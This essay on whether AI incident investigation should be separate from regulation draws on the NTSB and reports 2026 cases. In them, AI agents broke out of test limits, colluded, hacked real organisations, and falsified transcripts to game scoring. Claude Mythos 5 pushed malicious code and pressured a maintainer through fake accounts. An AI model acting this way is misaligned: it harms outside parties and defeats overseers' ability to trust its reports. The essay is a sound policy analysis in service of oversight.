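# Should AI incident investigation be institutionally separate from AI regulation?

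## What it means to separate investigation from regulation

Incident investigation means finding out what happened when something went wrong, and why, so that it does not happen again. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or escaped the limits people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Governments have long investigated accidents in older industries. Sometimes the agency that writes and enforces the safety rules (the regulator) investigates, and sometimes a separate public body with no power to make rules does. In the United States, separate bodies investigate transport accidents (the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB) and chemical accidents (the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB). Whether AI should have a similar body depends partly on which functions would be separated.

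### Four tasks after an incident

A small case is enough to tell the tasks apart. Among the recent harms that Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. After an event like that:

- Somebody who knows about it has to report it to somebody who can use the information.
- Somebody has to investigate: what did the system do, and which conditions allowed it?
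- Somebody may have to change the rules, for instance by requiring a person's approval before an AI system deletes files. A new rule binds every company it covers, including those that had no incident.
- Somebody may have to punish a breach, if the company broke a rule that already existed.

Regulators usually hold the powers to change rules and to punish. Enforcement means using legal power to order changes or punish breaches of rules.

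Reporting an incident is different from investigating it, though the two are easily confused. A report may be no more than a paragraph from an annoyed user, and Wei and Heim note that public databases of AI incidents often lack the information needed for safety learning. They call incident investigation in AI immature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours a system for reporting harms from AI, but treats whether existing regulators already have the authority to act on those reports as a separate question.

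The two tasks also conflict. Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Many companies will not voluntarily report incidents to an agency that may fine them for what they report. The conflict may be weaker in an investigation than in voluntary reporting, because an investigator with a subpoena can compel a witness to appear, or it may produce unhelpful answers instead of silence.

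### One investigation from start to finish

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The case is useful because it involved the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control.

Under U.S. federal law, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sets the rules for how people must notify it of civil aircraft accidents, and it must investigate every one. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that someone may have caused the accident by an intentional criminal act. In that case, the FBI takes the lead, and the NTSB may continue its own investigation.

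Investigators then secure the evidence. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets them enter the site and inspect any related record, and it lets only the NTSB decide how to test parts and who may watch. Since 2024, the NTSB has also been able to demand recorders and design data from manufacturers and their suppliers, in enough detail to run its own simulations. After the Washington collision, the team recovered about 90 percent of both aircraft from the Potomac River, according to the lead investigator's presentation, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Banning, 2026). Two months later, crews flew the same paths at night in matching aircraft so that investigators could work out what each pilot had been able to see.

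Interviews and hearings overlap with this. The NTSB can put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. Under the U.S. Code, a federal court can order someone to comply with a subpoena and punish them if they disobey. The NTSB held a three-day hearing in the summer of 2025, and its public file on the collision eventually exceeded 19,000 pages. Through its "party system", the NTSB lets organisations with relevant expertise take part in the fact-finding. Banning lists 13 in this investigation, including the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer, the controllers' union, the Army and the FAA. In *Media Resources*, the NTSB warns that a party that releases information without permission risks exclusion.

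The NTSB's politically appointed members determine the probable cause. *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the NTSB's usual target for reaching this stage, and the members met in public on 27 January 2026, two days short of a year after the crash. The FAA had taken part in the fact-finding, but the law bars it and every other agency from the decision. The probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first: it had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Congress seems to have had such cases in mind when it allowed the NTSB to ask the Secretary of Transportation to investigate an accident on its behalf only if nobody has alleged wrongdoing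 or neglect by the government.

A safety recommendation is a change that an investigator proposes and the recipient may refuse. The final report contained 50 recommendations, 33 of them addressed to the FAA. Several were for new regulations, including one that would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.

The NTSB can, however, make recommendations before an investigation ends, and the two urgent ones it issued on 11 March 2025, six weeks after the crash, best show the limits of its power. It asked the FAA to close a stretch of the helicopter route while certain runways were in use, and to find another route for helicopters. The NTSB had identified the danger but had no power to close the route, so the decision fell to the FAA, which closed it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and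 Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the FAA followed up with a binding interim rule in January 2026.

The NTSB then follows up on each recommendation, which usually takes several years, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The Secretary may adopt all of it, adopt part of it or refuse, but must give a timetable for whatever the department will do and reasons for whatever it won't. The NTSB publishes the answer. This legal duty to reply publicly and justify any refusal is a required response. That section of the Code places the duty on the Secretary, but manufacturers, unions and trade bodies receive recommendations too. The advice to recipients in the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* begins "Please respond."

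The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to the FAA's administrator on 17 February. By late July, the NTSB's chair was complaining publicly that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a remedy, though she credited Congress with progress (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, including its position on requiring ADS-B In. That judgment has no legal effect, so the NTSB can only publish it, repeat it and press Congress to act.

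The U.S. Code protects NTSB investigations with fines of up to $1,000 a day for breaking the rules on notification and evidence, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly hiding wreckage. But the NTSB cannot fine anyone for causing an accident or rejecting a recommendation.

### Degrees of separation

In the least separated arrangement, one body both regulates and investigates. Federal law on locomotive accidents comes close to this. Under the law as given in OpenJurist's *49 USC 20703*, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department also regulates railways, investigates the accident, inspects the affected parts and reports on the cause. But the same law keeps that report out of lawsuits for damages. Legal protection for an investigator's report therefore does not require a separate investigator, and an argument for protecting reports is not automatically an argument for separate investigators.

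Functional separation keeps investigation inside the regulator but places it in its own unit, with limits on what that unit passes to enforcement staff. The FAA, for example, has had its own accident investigation office, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) restated in a July order on handling NTSB recommendations that it has its own authority to investigate accidents. The limits are essential because an office that hands its files to enforcement staff is barely separate from them.

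Institutional separation means that investigations are done by a body that the regulator does not direct, fund or staff. The NTSB is one example. Its guidance (NTSB, 2024) describes it as an independent agency outside both the Department of Transportation and the FAA. But the law requires the NTSB and other agencies to exchange appropriate information about an accident, and those agencies may also question the same witnesses themselves. What a pilot or engineer tells the NTSB could therefore reach the regulator.

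A company can also let private outsiders investigate its own incident. They may be entirely separate from the regulator, but unless a law gives them more, they have only the access and powers the company agrees to.

### The parts of independence

An investigative body can be independent of a regulator in several ways, and it can have some without others. The NTSB has most of them by law, some more fully than others.

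When the NTSB sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other agency may insist on reviewing it first. This rule protects the request from outside review more than it protects the agency's funding. For fiscal year 2026, the NTSB submitted the president's figure of $145 million and 445 full-time staff. That $145 million is $5 million less than the president's budget had proposed for the year before.

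The president nominates the five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, so the appointments are political. At the January 2026 meeting, the chair introduced only two colleagues. A career investigator, rather than a member, leads each inquiry, which keeps the handling of evidence somewhat separate from the political appointments.

The NTSB has much stronger legal powers and much more freedom to publish. It can issue subpoenas and control testing. By statute, it must publish a report on every accident it investigates, and it doesn't need the FAA to approve the text.

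Formal separation does not itself provide enough investigators. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* counted fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, and questioned the NTSB's independence because it relies on outside help. Much of that help comes through the party system, from companies and agencies whose own conduct may be at issue. Other bodies could have a different mix of powers and resources. For example, a unit inside a regulator might have subpoena power but no budget of its own, while outsiders invited by a company might have plenty of money but no right to publish.

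### What "blame-free" means

A blame-free investigation seeks causes and does not assign fault or legal liability. The federal regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* describes NTSB inquiries as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and do not exist to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame".

The reasoning behind separate investigation is that individual error explains little. In *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) called human error in complex systems a consequence, not a cause, and gave the example of a train that hit a truck at a crossing in Mendon, Missouri, in 2022. The NTSB found that the crossing's design made approaching trains hard to see and did not blame the truck's driver. The state later addressed 49 other crossings as well.

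A blame-free report can still name those involved. The finding on the Washington collision names the FAA, the Army, the helicopter's crew and the control tower team, and a phrase like "failure to act on recommendations" is hard to read as neutral. People can also still sue, although the statute keeps every part of the NTSB's report out of civil actions for damages. Courts apply this rule. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge threw out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. But under the regulation in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, the protection applies to the report containing the NTSB's own determinations, such as probable cause. Claimants can still call witnesses and hire engineers, and a court may order access to cockpit recordings, under seal, if a fair trial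 requires it.

As worded, the bar on using a blame-free inquiry's conclusions covers only civil actions for damages. It does not cover criminal prosecutions or a regulator's penalties, and prosecutors and regulators can gather their own evidence. Such an inquiry, whose purpose is to find causes, therefore offers less protection than immunity.

### The positions and the questions that divide them

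Supporters of a separate AI investigator expect people to speak more openly to somebody who cannot punish them, and doubt that a regulator will examine its own mistakes closely. The Washington collision is the kind of case they have in mind. Those who would leave investigation to the regulator answer that it can order a fix as soon as it finds a fault, whereas an outside investigator can only recommend one. Mixed designs between these positions include functional separation and a separate body whose recommendations require a response. Some would rely, at least for now, on the companies and the outsiders they invite to investigate.

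People disagree about separation partly because they differ in how much punishment they would give up to learn more. Much of the disagreement is also about facts. One question is whether people disclose more under a safe harbour, a legal promise that information given in good faith will not be used to punish the giver. Another is whether recipients carry out recommendations they are free to refuse. The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the investigator judges to have been satisfactorily carried out, and it depends on which recommendations are counted. It is also uncertain whether investigators stay independent after years of political appointments and tight budgets, and how much evidence from aviation and chemical plants can predict about AI.

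## Investigation by AI companies and the outsiders they invite

In the main AI incidents of 2026, the organisation running the AI system also carried out the first investigation and decided whether outsiders could take part. No reporting law required an independent inquiry. Among outsiders, companies turned most often to METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

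Companies defend this arrangement on practical grounds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the material could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to outsiders, who must have expertise and hold no shares in the company, and has them publish their conclusions.

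### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped the limits of the test, cooperated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and an unreleased research prototype. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first bad behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved. A company can't invite anyone to investigate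 an incident it hasn't noticed, so this kind of delay is a weakness of any arrangement that starts with an invitation.

On 28 July, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions.

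The Decoder describes two groups of questions in the proposal. The first is about the behaviour itself: which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards switched on, and how the agents' reasoning developed. It also includes whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is about causes: whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

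### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined them under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, for a total of six days.

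The agreement fixed seven questions in advance:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

The first six have close counterparts in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Everything else was out of scope. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, or how training had produced the behaviour. They were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The terms therefore covered what happened and part of why it happened, but not prevention.

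OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that 13 July was the last day of meaningful attacks on Hugging Face. The inquiry therefore left out activity that OpenAI described in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI said that agents had been communicating without permission in training since May, and that they went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July.

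The access was generous in some respects and well short of METR's proposal in others:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents; not the main model, about 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of which arrived on the third visit |
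| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so that even its own researchers could not use it. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous system, but it also meant that nobody could test how the model would behave in a similar situation.

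The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems for transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, so they had to ask OpenAI for them. On the first visit they received about 80, then about 200 more, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, saying the full set would take substantial time to put together. On the second visit the investigators worked out that their transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple, open search, and the investigators estimate that the final set captures a bit over 90% of the agents' activity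 on their main communication channel.

A two-day inquiry would have been based on less than a third of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for fixing that, since nothing obliged it to. An NTSB investigator in the same position could have subpoenaed the missing evidence.

Three people could not read all the material even in six days, because most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Wijk and colleagues handed most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. They also made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. In one case an attacking agent had plainly disguised a malicious contribution to a private software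 project, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make the deception clear. A second analysis agent, asked to review the write-up, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They also say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, which seems right. Any public investigator with a similar volume of evidence would face the same problem, though it might choose a model that was not involved in the incident.

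### What the inquiry added to OpenAI's first account

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, and none in which it tried to.

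Wijk and colleagues also revised the motive given in the first account, which was that the models were after the test's solutions. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, a flaw that the test's own developers estimate affects 30 to 40% of its targets. An agent convinced that its task had no solution would have had little use for stolen ones. An analysis agent sorted 100 of the attackers by apparent motive and put scoring first for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records first for about 30. These figures are less reliable than the overall finding, because the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

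On their third visit, the investigators found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every instance they found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the scoring system rather than people. This discovery matters most for future investigations because transcripts are the main evidence in an incident like this, and the investigators' first search for deception had missed the falsification entirely.

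### Wanting to be invited back

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, and paraphrases replaced some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about the main model's training and use. The investigators state in the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

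That statement covers cuts the company made, but not anything the investigators softened themselves. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit that they had a reason to soften the report. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive claims. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone, among other things, in response to OpenAI's feedback.

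This probably doesn't do much damage to the report's factual findings. The report gives methods and error estimates for its counts of agents and transcripts, and it includes plenty that is awkward for OpenAI, such as the 30% figure. The effect on emphasis is harder to judge, because neither the footnote nor the redaction statement identifies the passages that would have been blunter. The investigators deserve credit for the admission, since nobody would otherwise have known.

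A company that invites outsiders to investigate could in effect punish them by not inviting them, or anyone like them, again. This reverses the usual worry about investigations, which is that witnesses will hold back if the investigator can punish them. The NTSB needs no invitation, so it cannot be punished in this way.

Money seems a smaller concern. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, so it could have paid for the computing itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

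The investigators nevertheless call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and answered their questions openly at a busy time. It also raised the limits on how fast they could run its models, and kept inviting them back when they said the data were incomplete. The report came out on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period it covered. The NTSB took about as long to issue its first urgent recommendations after the Washington collision, and almost a year to determine the cause. Speed is an advantage when a developer may release several new models in a year. However, an inquiry that doesn't have to consider remedies has less to do.

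Critics reply that OpenAI set restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. Some praise the three investigators and criticize only the company. They would be satisfied if investigators had access like the NTSB's and full editorial control, and if companies won't grant that voluntarily, they want legislation to require it after sufficiently serious incidents. This is close to the case for a federal investigator. The critics are right that OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, and the most harmful limit was the exclusion of training and remedies. But without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's account in the summer of 2026, and the three investigators added to what it knows about the agents' motives and the reliability of the records.

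### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

The threat of an outside inquiry can change what a company finds before the outsiders report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It carried out the review with Irregular, a firm that was also conducting its own investigation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

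In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had attacked real targets that they took for part of a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' own motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm. For a fuller assessment in September, it reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried the company most, from various points in the transcript. When researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model's behaviour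 did not change meaningfully, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

This is good evidence that a company can publicly correct itself to its own disadvantage. It also shows how much an investigation depends on being able to run the model, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do with the main model in their case. But the explanation more favorable to Anthropic's models came first, when public attention was probably greatest.

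Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September, is broader than OpenAI's. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The inquiry covers all four incidents and will initially run for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

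The eight weeks after that announcement ended in November. METR's list of updates up to 23 November includes no findings from the inquiry and no separate statement about it. The list also omits the Hugging Face report, so this is only weak evidence that METR published neither. For now, the public description of the terms comes from Anthropic.

Two other METR projects at Anthropic suggest what publication might involve, although both were risk assessments, not incident inquiries. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. The evaluators had much greater access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the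 evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but the trade-off is easy to understand. The more an outsider sees, the more the company will want to keep confidential, so readers have to trust the outsider's judgement. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues against relying on that kind of trust in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra says that the science of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods yet, so it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" companies' claims. On this view, the evidence itself has to be public so that other researchers can argue about what it means.

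### Two investigations of one incident in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department, describes an incident of its own in its *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. They found that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering this. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and agents had taken unsanctioned action in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it.

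AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so, like OpenAI and Anthropic, it was investigating an event that its own decisions had contributed to. It published its first report within a week. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers did not yet know at that point when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

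On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of why the model had behaved as it did. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent of its own. The two had different evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and examines all nine transcripts, one of them in depth. If those 43 runs are the Mythos 5 share of AISI's 122, the other models took unsanctioned actions in one of their 79 runs. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) built simulated copies of the original test and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. They could also compare models from different companies.

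The AISI team found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic judged its model to have shown severe overreach and dishonesty. The company could instead have put most of the blame on AISI's decision to allow internet access.

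According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested and saw newer models behave better, but they disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. In its September work on its own incidents, Anthropic had suggested that changes in training had reduced the biased reasoning, but cautioned that its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. If training explains the improvement, Anthropic has at least part of a remedy, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being tested, they might behave no better than older ones outside a test.

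More experiments on the newer models might settle the question, but AISI needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release. In September, one day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Infosecurity Magazine noted a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. AISI still published its critical findings the following month. The METR agreement covers the four incidents in Anthropic's own testing but not the one at AISI, so it does not assign a third party to decide which explanation is correct.

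## The case for a separate, blame-free investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, argued in The Guardian that Congress should create a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. When planes crash, they wrote, government investigators "arrive with legal authority to compel evidence". As far as they knew in September 2026, nobody had examined the Hugging Face incident except at OpenAI's discretion. They argued that only luck had limited the harm from AI so far, and that "luck is no substitute for the law". Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length.

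That article is mostly about getting investigators into a company without an invitation. The full position also holds that the investigator should be separate from the regulator and should look for causes rather than for someone to punish. Congress made the case for separation in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which made the NTSB a fully independent agency. It reasoned that an accident investigator will sometimes have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no federal agency can do that properly "unless it is totally separate and independent from any other department".

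### Three arguments

One argument is that a regulator should not judge itself:

1. Serious accidents in a regulated industry often happen partly because a rule was missing, badly designed or not enforced.
2. The regulator is responsible for those rules, so an honest inquiry may have to criticise it.
3. Organisations are poor judges of their own mistakes.

Therefore somebody outside the regulator should investigate.

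The Washington collision is a good example of this, since the NTSB listed the FAA's own decisions first among the causes. An outside investigator has to exist before an incident and investigate first. If the regulator stepped aside only when its conduct was in question, it would already have handled the most perishable evidence by the time an investigation showed that it should step aside.

The argument is currently weaker for AI in the United States, which has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA. An investigator there would more often find that a rule was missing than that an agency had applied one badly. But governments can contribute to AI incidents in other ways, as Britain's AISI did in its own test. A separate investigator also has interests of its own. The NTSB had urged the FAA for years to require ADS-B In, so it had something to gain from finding that the equipment would have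 helped over Washington.

The argument about candour goes like this:

1. Some of what an investigator needs is known only to the people involved, such as what a pilot saw or why an engineer left a safeguard off.
2. People hold back from anyone who may use their words to punish them.
3. An investigator who cannot punish, and who keeps testimony from those who can, gives them less reason to hold back.

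Therefore investigators should be separate from enforcers.

How far the second premise holds is a separate factual question. Even if it holds completely, the argument supports separating investigators only from enforcement staff, which a regulator could in principle do internally. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes how airlines and hospitals do this within a single organisation. Their safety teams usually keep what they learn out of disciplinary processes so that staff will speak openly. These teams carry out most routine investigations, often in days or weeks.

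AI companies may also fear lawsuits more than a regulator. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, suggests that product liability for software could make it harder for companies to collect incidents. Many already gather user complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Addressing the fear of lawsuits requires a rule on what courts may use as evidence, which moving the investigator out of the regulator does not provide.

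The last argument is about how widely an inquiry looks:

1. An inquiry into a breach asks whether somebody broke a rule, and it can stop once it has the answer.
2. Accidents usually have several causes, and many of them break no rule.

Therefore an inquiry into breaches will miss causes that somebody could have fixed.

Accident investigators often use the Swiss cheese model. As Winfield and colleagues explain it, safety depends on several layers of defence, from alarms and training to management decisions and regulation. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The investigator's job is to find out why each hole was there.

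An early death involving AI shows how a blame-free investigation can cover more than a prosecution. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and brought no case against the company. The NTSB put the driver's inattention first too, but it also cited Uber's poor safety culture, software not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing. Prosecution is an extreme comparison, though, and a regulator would probably have looked more widely than the prosecutors did.

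A British example better shows what a regulator might miss. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) is part of the transport ministry but separate from the aviation regulator. Its *30 years of investigating serious incidents* describes an inquiry that got little press and produced six recommendations. These led Airbus to redesign the fuel systems of the A340 and A380, and regulators to require independent low-fuel warnings on large aircraft. An aircraft without such a warning had evidently met the old certification rules, so an inquiry into breaches would have found nothing wrong on this point. The same is probably true of the impossible tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, since it is hard to think of a rule against them.

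Still, Congress could tell a regulator to look for causes, and federal law on locomotive accidents already comes close to that. So of the three arguments, only the one about self-judgement requires a body outside the regulator. A reliable barrier between investigators and enforcement staff would address the concern about candour. A mandate to study causes, with staff whose job does not depend on proving a breach, would address the concern about breadth. A separate body is one way to get all of these at once.

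### How American aviation arrived at separation

Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the US Department of Commerce both regulated aviation and investigated crashes. It licensed pilots and aircraft and ran the radio beacons that guided them. In 1934 Congress barred the use of the department's accident reports in lawsuits. This protection came before any institutional separation and was meant to solve a different problem.

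Doubts about self-investigation intensified after a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri in May 1935, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department's Bureau of Air Commerce wrote the official account of the crash and found mainly against the airline. TWA blamed a radio beacon that the Bureau itself ran. The Bureau therefore had a conflict of interest, whether or not the beacon was at fault. A Senate committee under Royal Copeland took up the dispute and sharply criticised the Bureau in 1936.

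Congress responded with the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which set up a three-member Air Safety Board that included one active airline pilot. The board was formally part of the new Civil Aeronautics Authority but worked independently. Much like modern investigation boards, it could investigate accidents, determine probable cause and recommend changes, but it had no part in making the rules.

The board lasted less than two years before President Roosevelt abolished it in 1940 as part of a wider reorganisation. He gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and regulated fares and routes. The change was meant to end the division of responsibility for civil aviation among several sets of officials, who did not always get along. Airline pilots objected. They could point out that American airlines had gone 17 months without a fatal accident until a crash in Virginia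 killed 25 people, including another senator, two months after the board was abolished. The timing proves very little, because fatal airline accidents were too rare for a gap of that length to mean much, and a change of investigators could hardly have made flying more dangerous within two months.

In 1958 Congress gave responsibility for safety rules to what became the FAA and left accident investigation with the Civil Aeronautics Board. This separated investigation from safety regulation again, though largely as a side effect. Congress mainly wanted to put one agency in charge of the airspace after a series of mid-air collisions.

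The NTSB opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. The problem this time was that different agencies had been investigating rail, road and air accidents. The NTSB reached its findings independently of the Secretary, but it relied on the department for money and administrative support. The FAA was now part of the same department, so in that respect the investigator had moved closer to the regulator.

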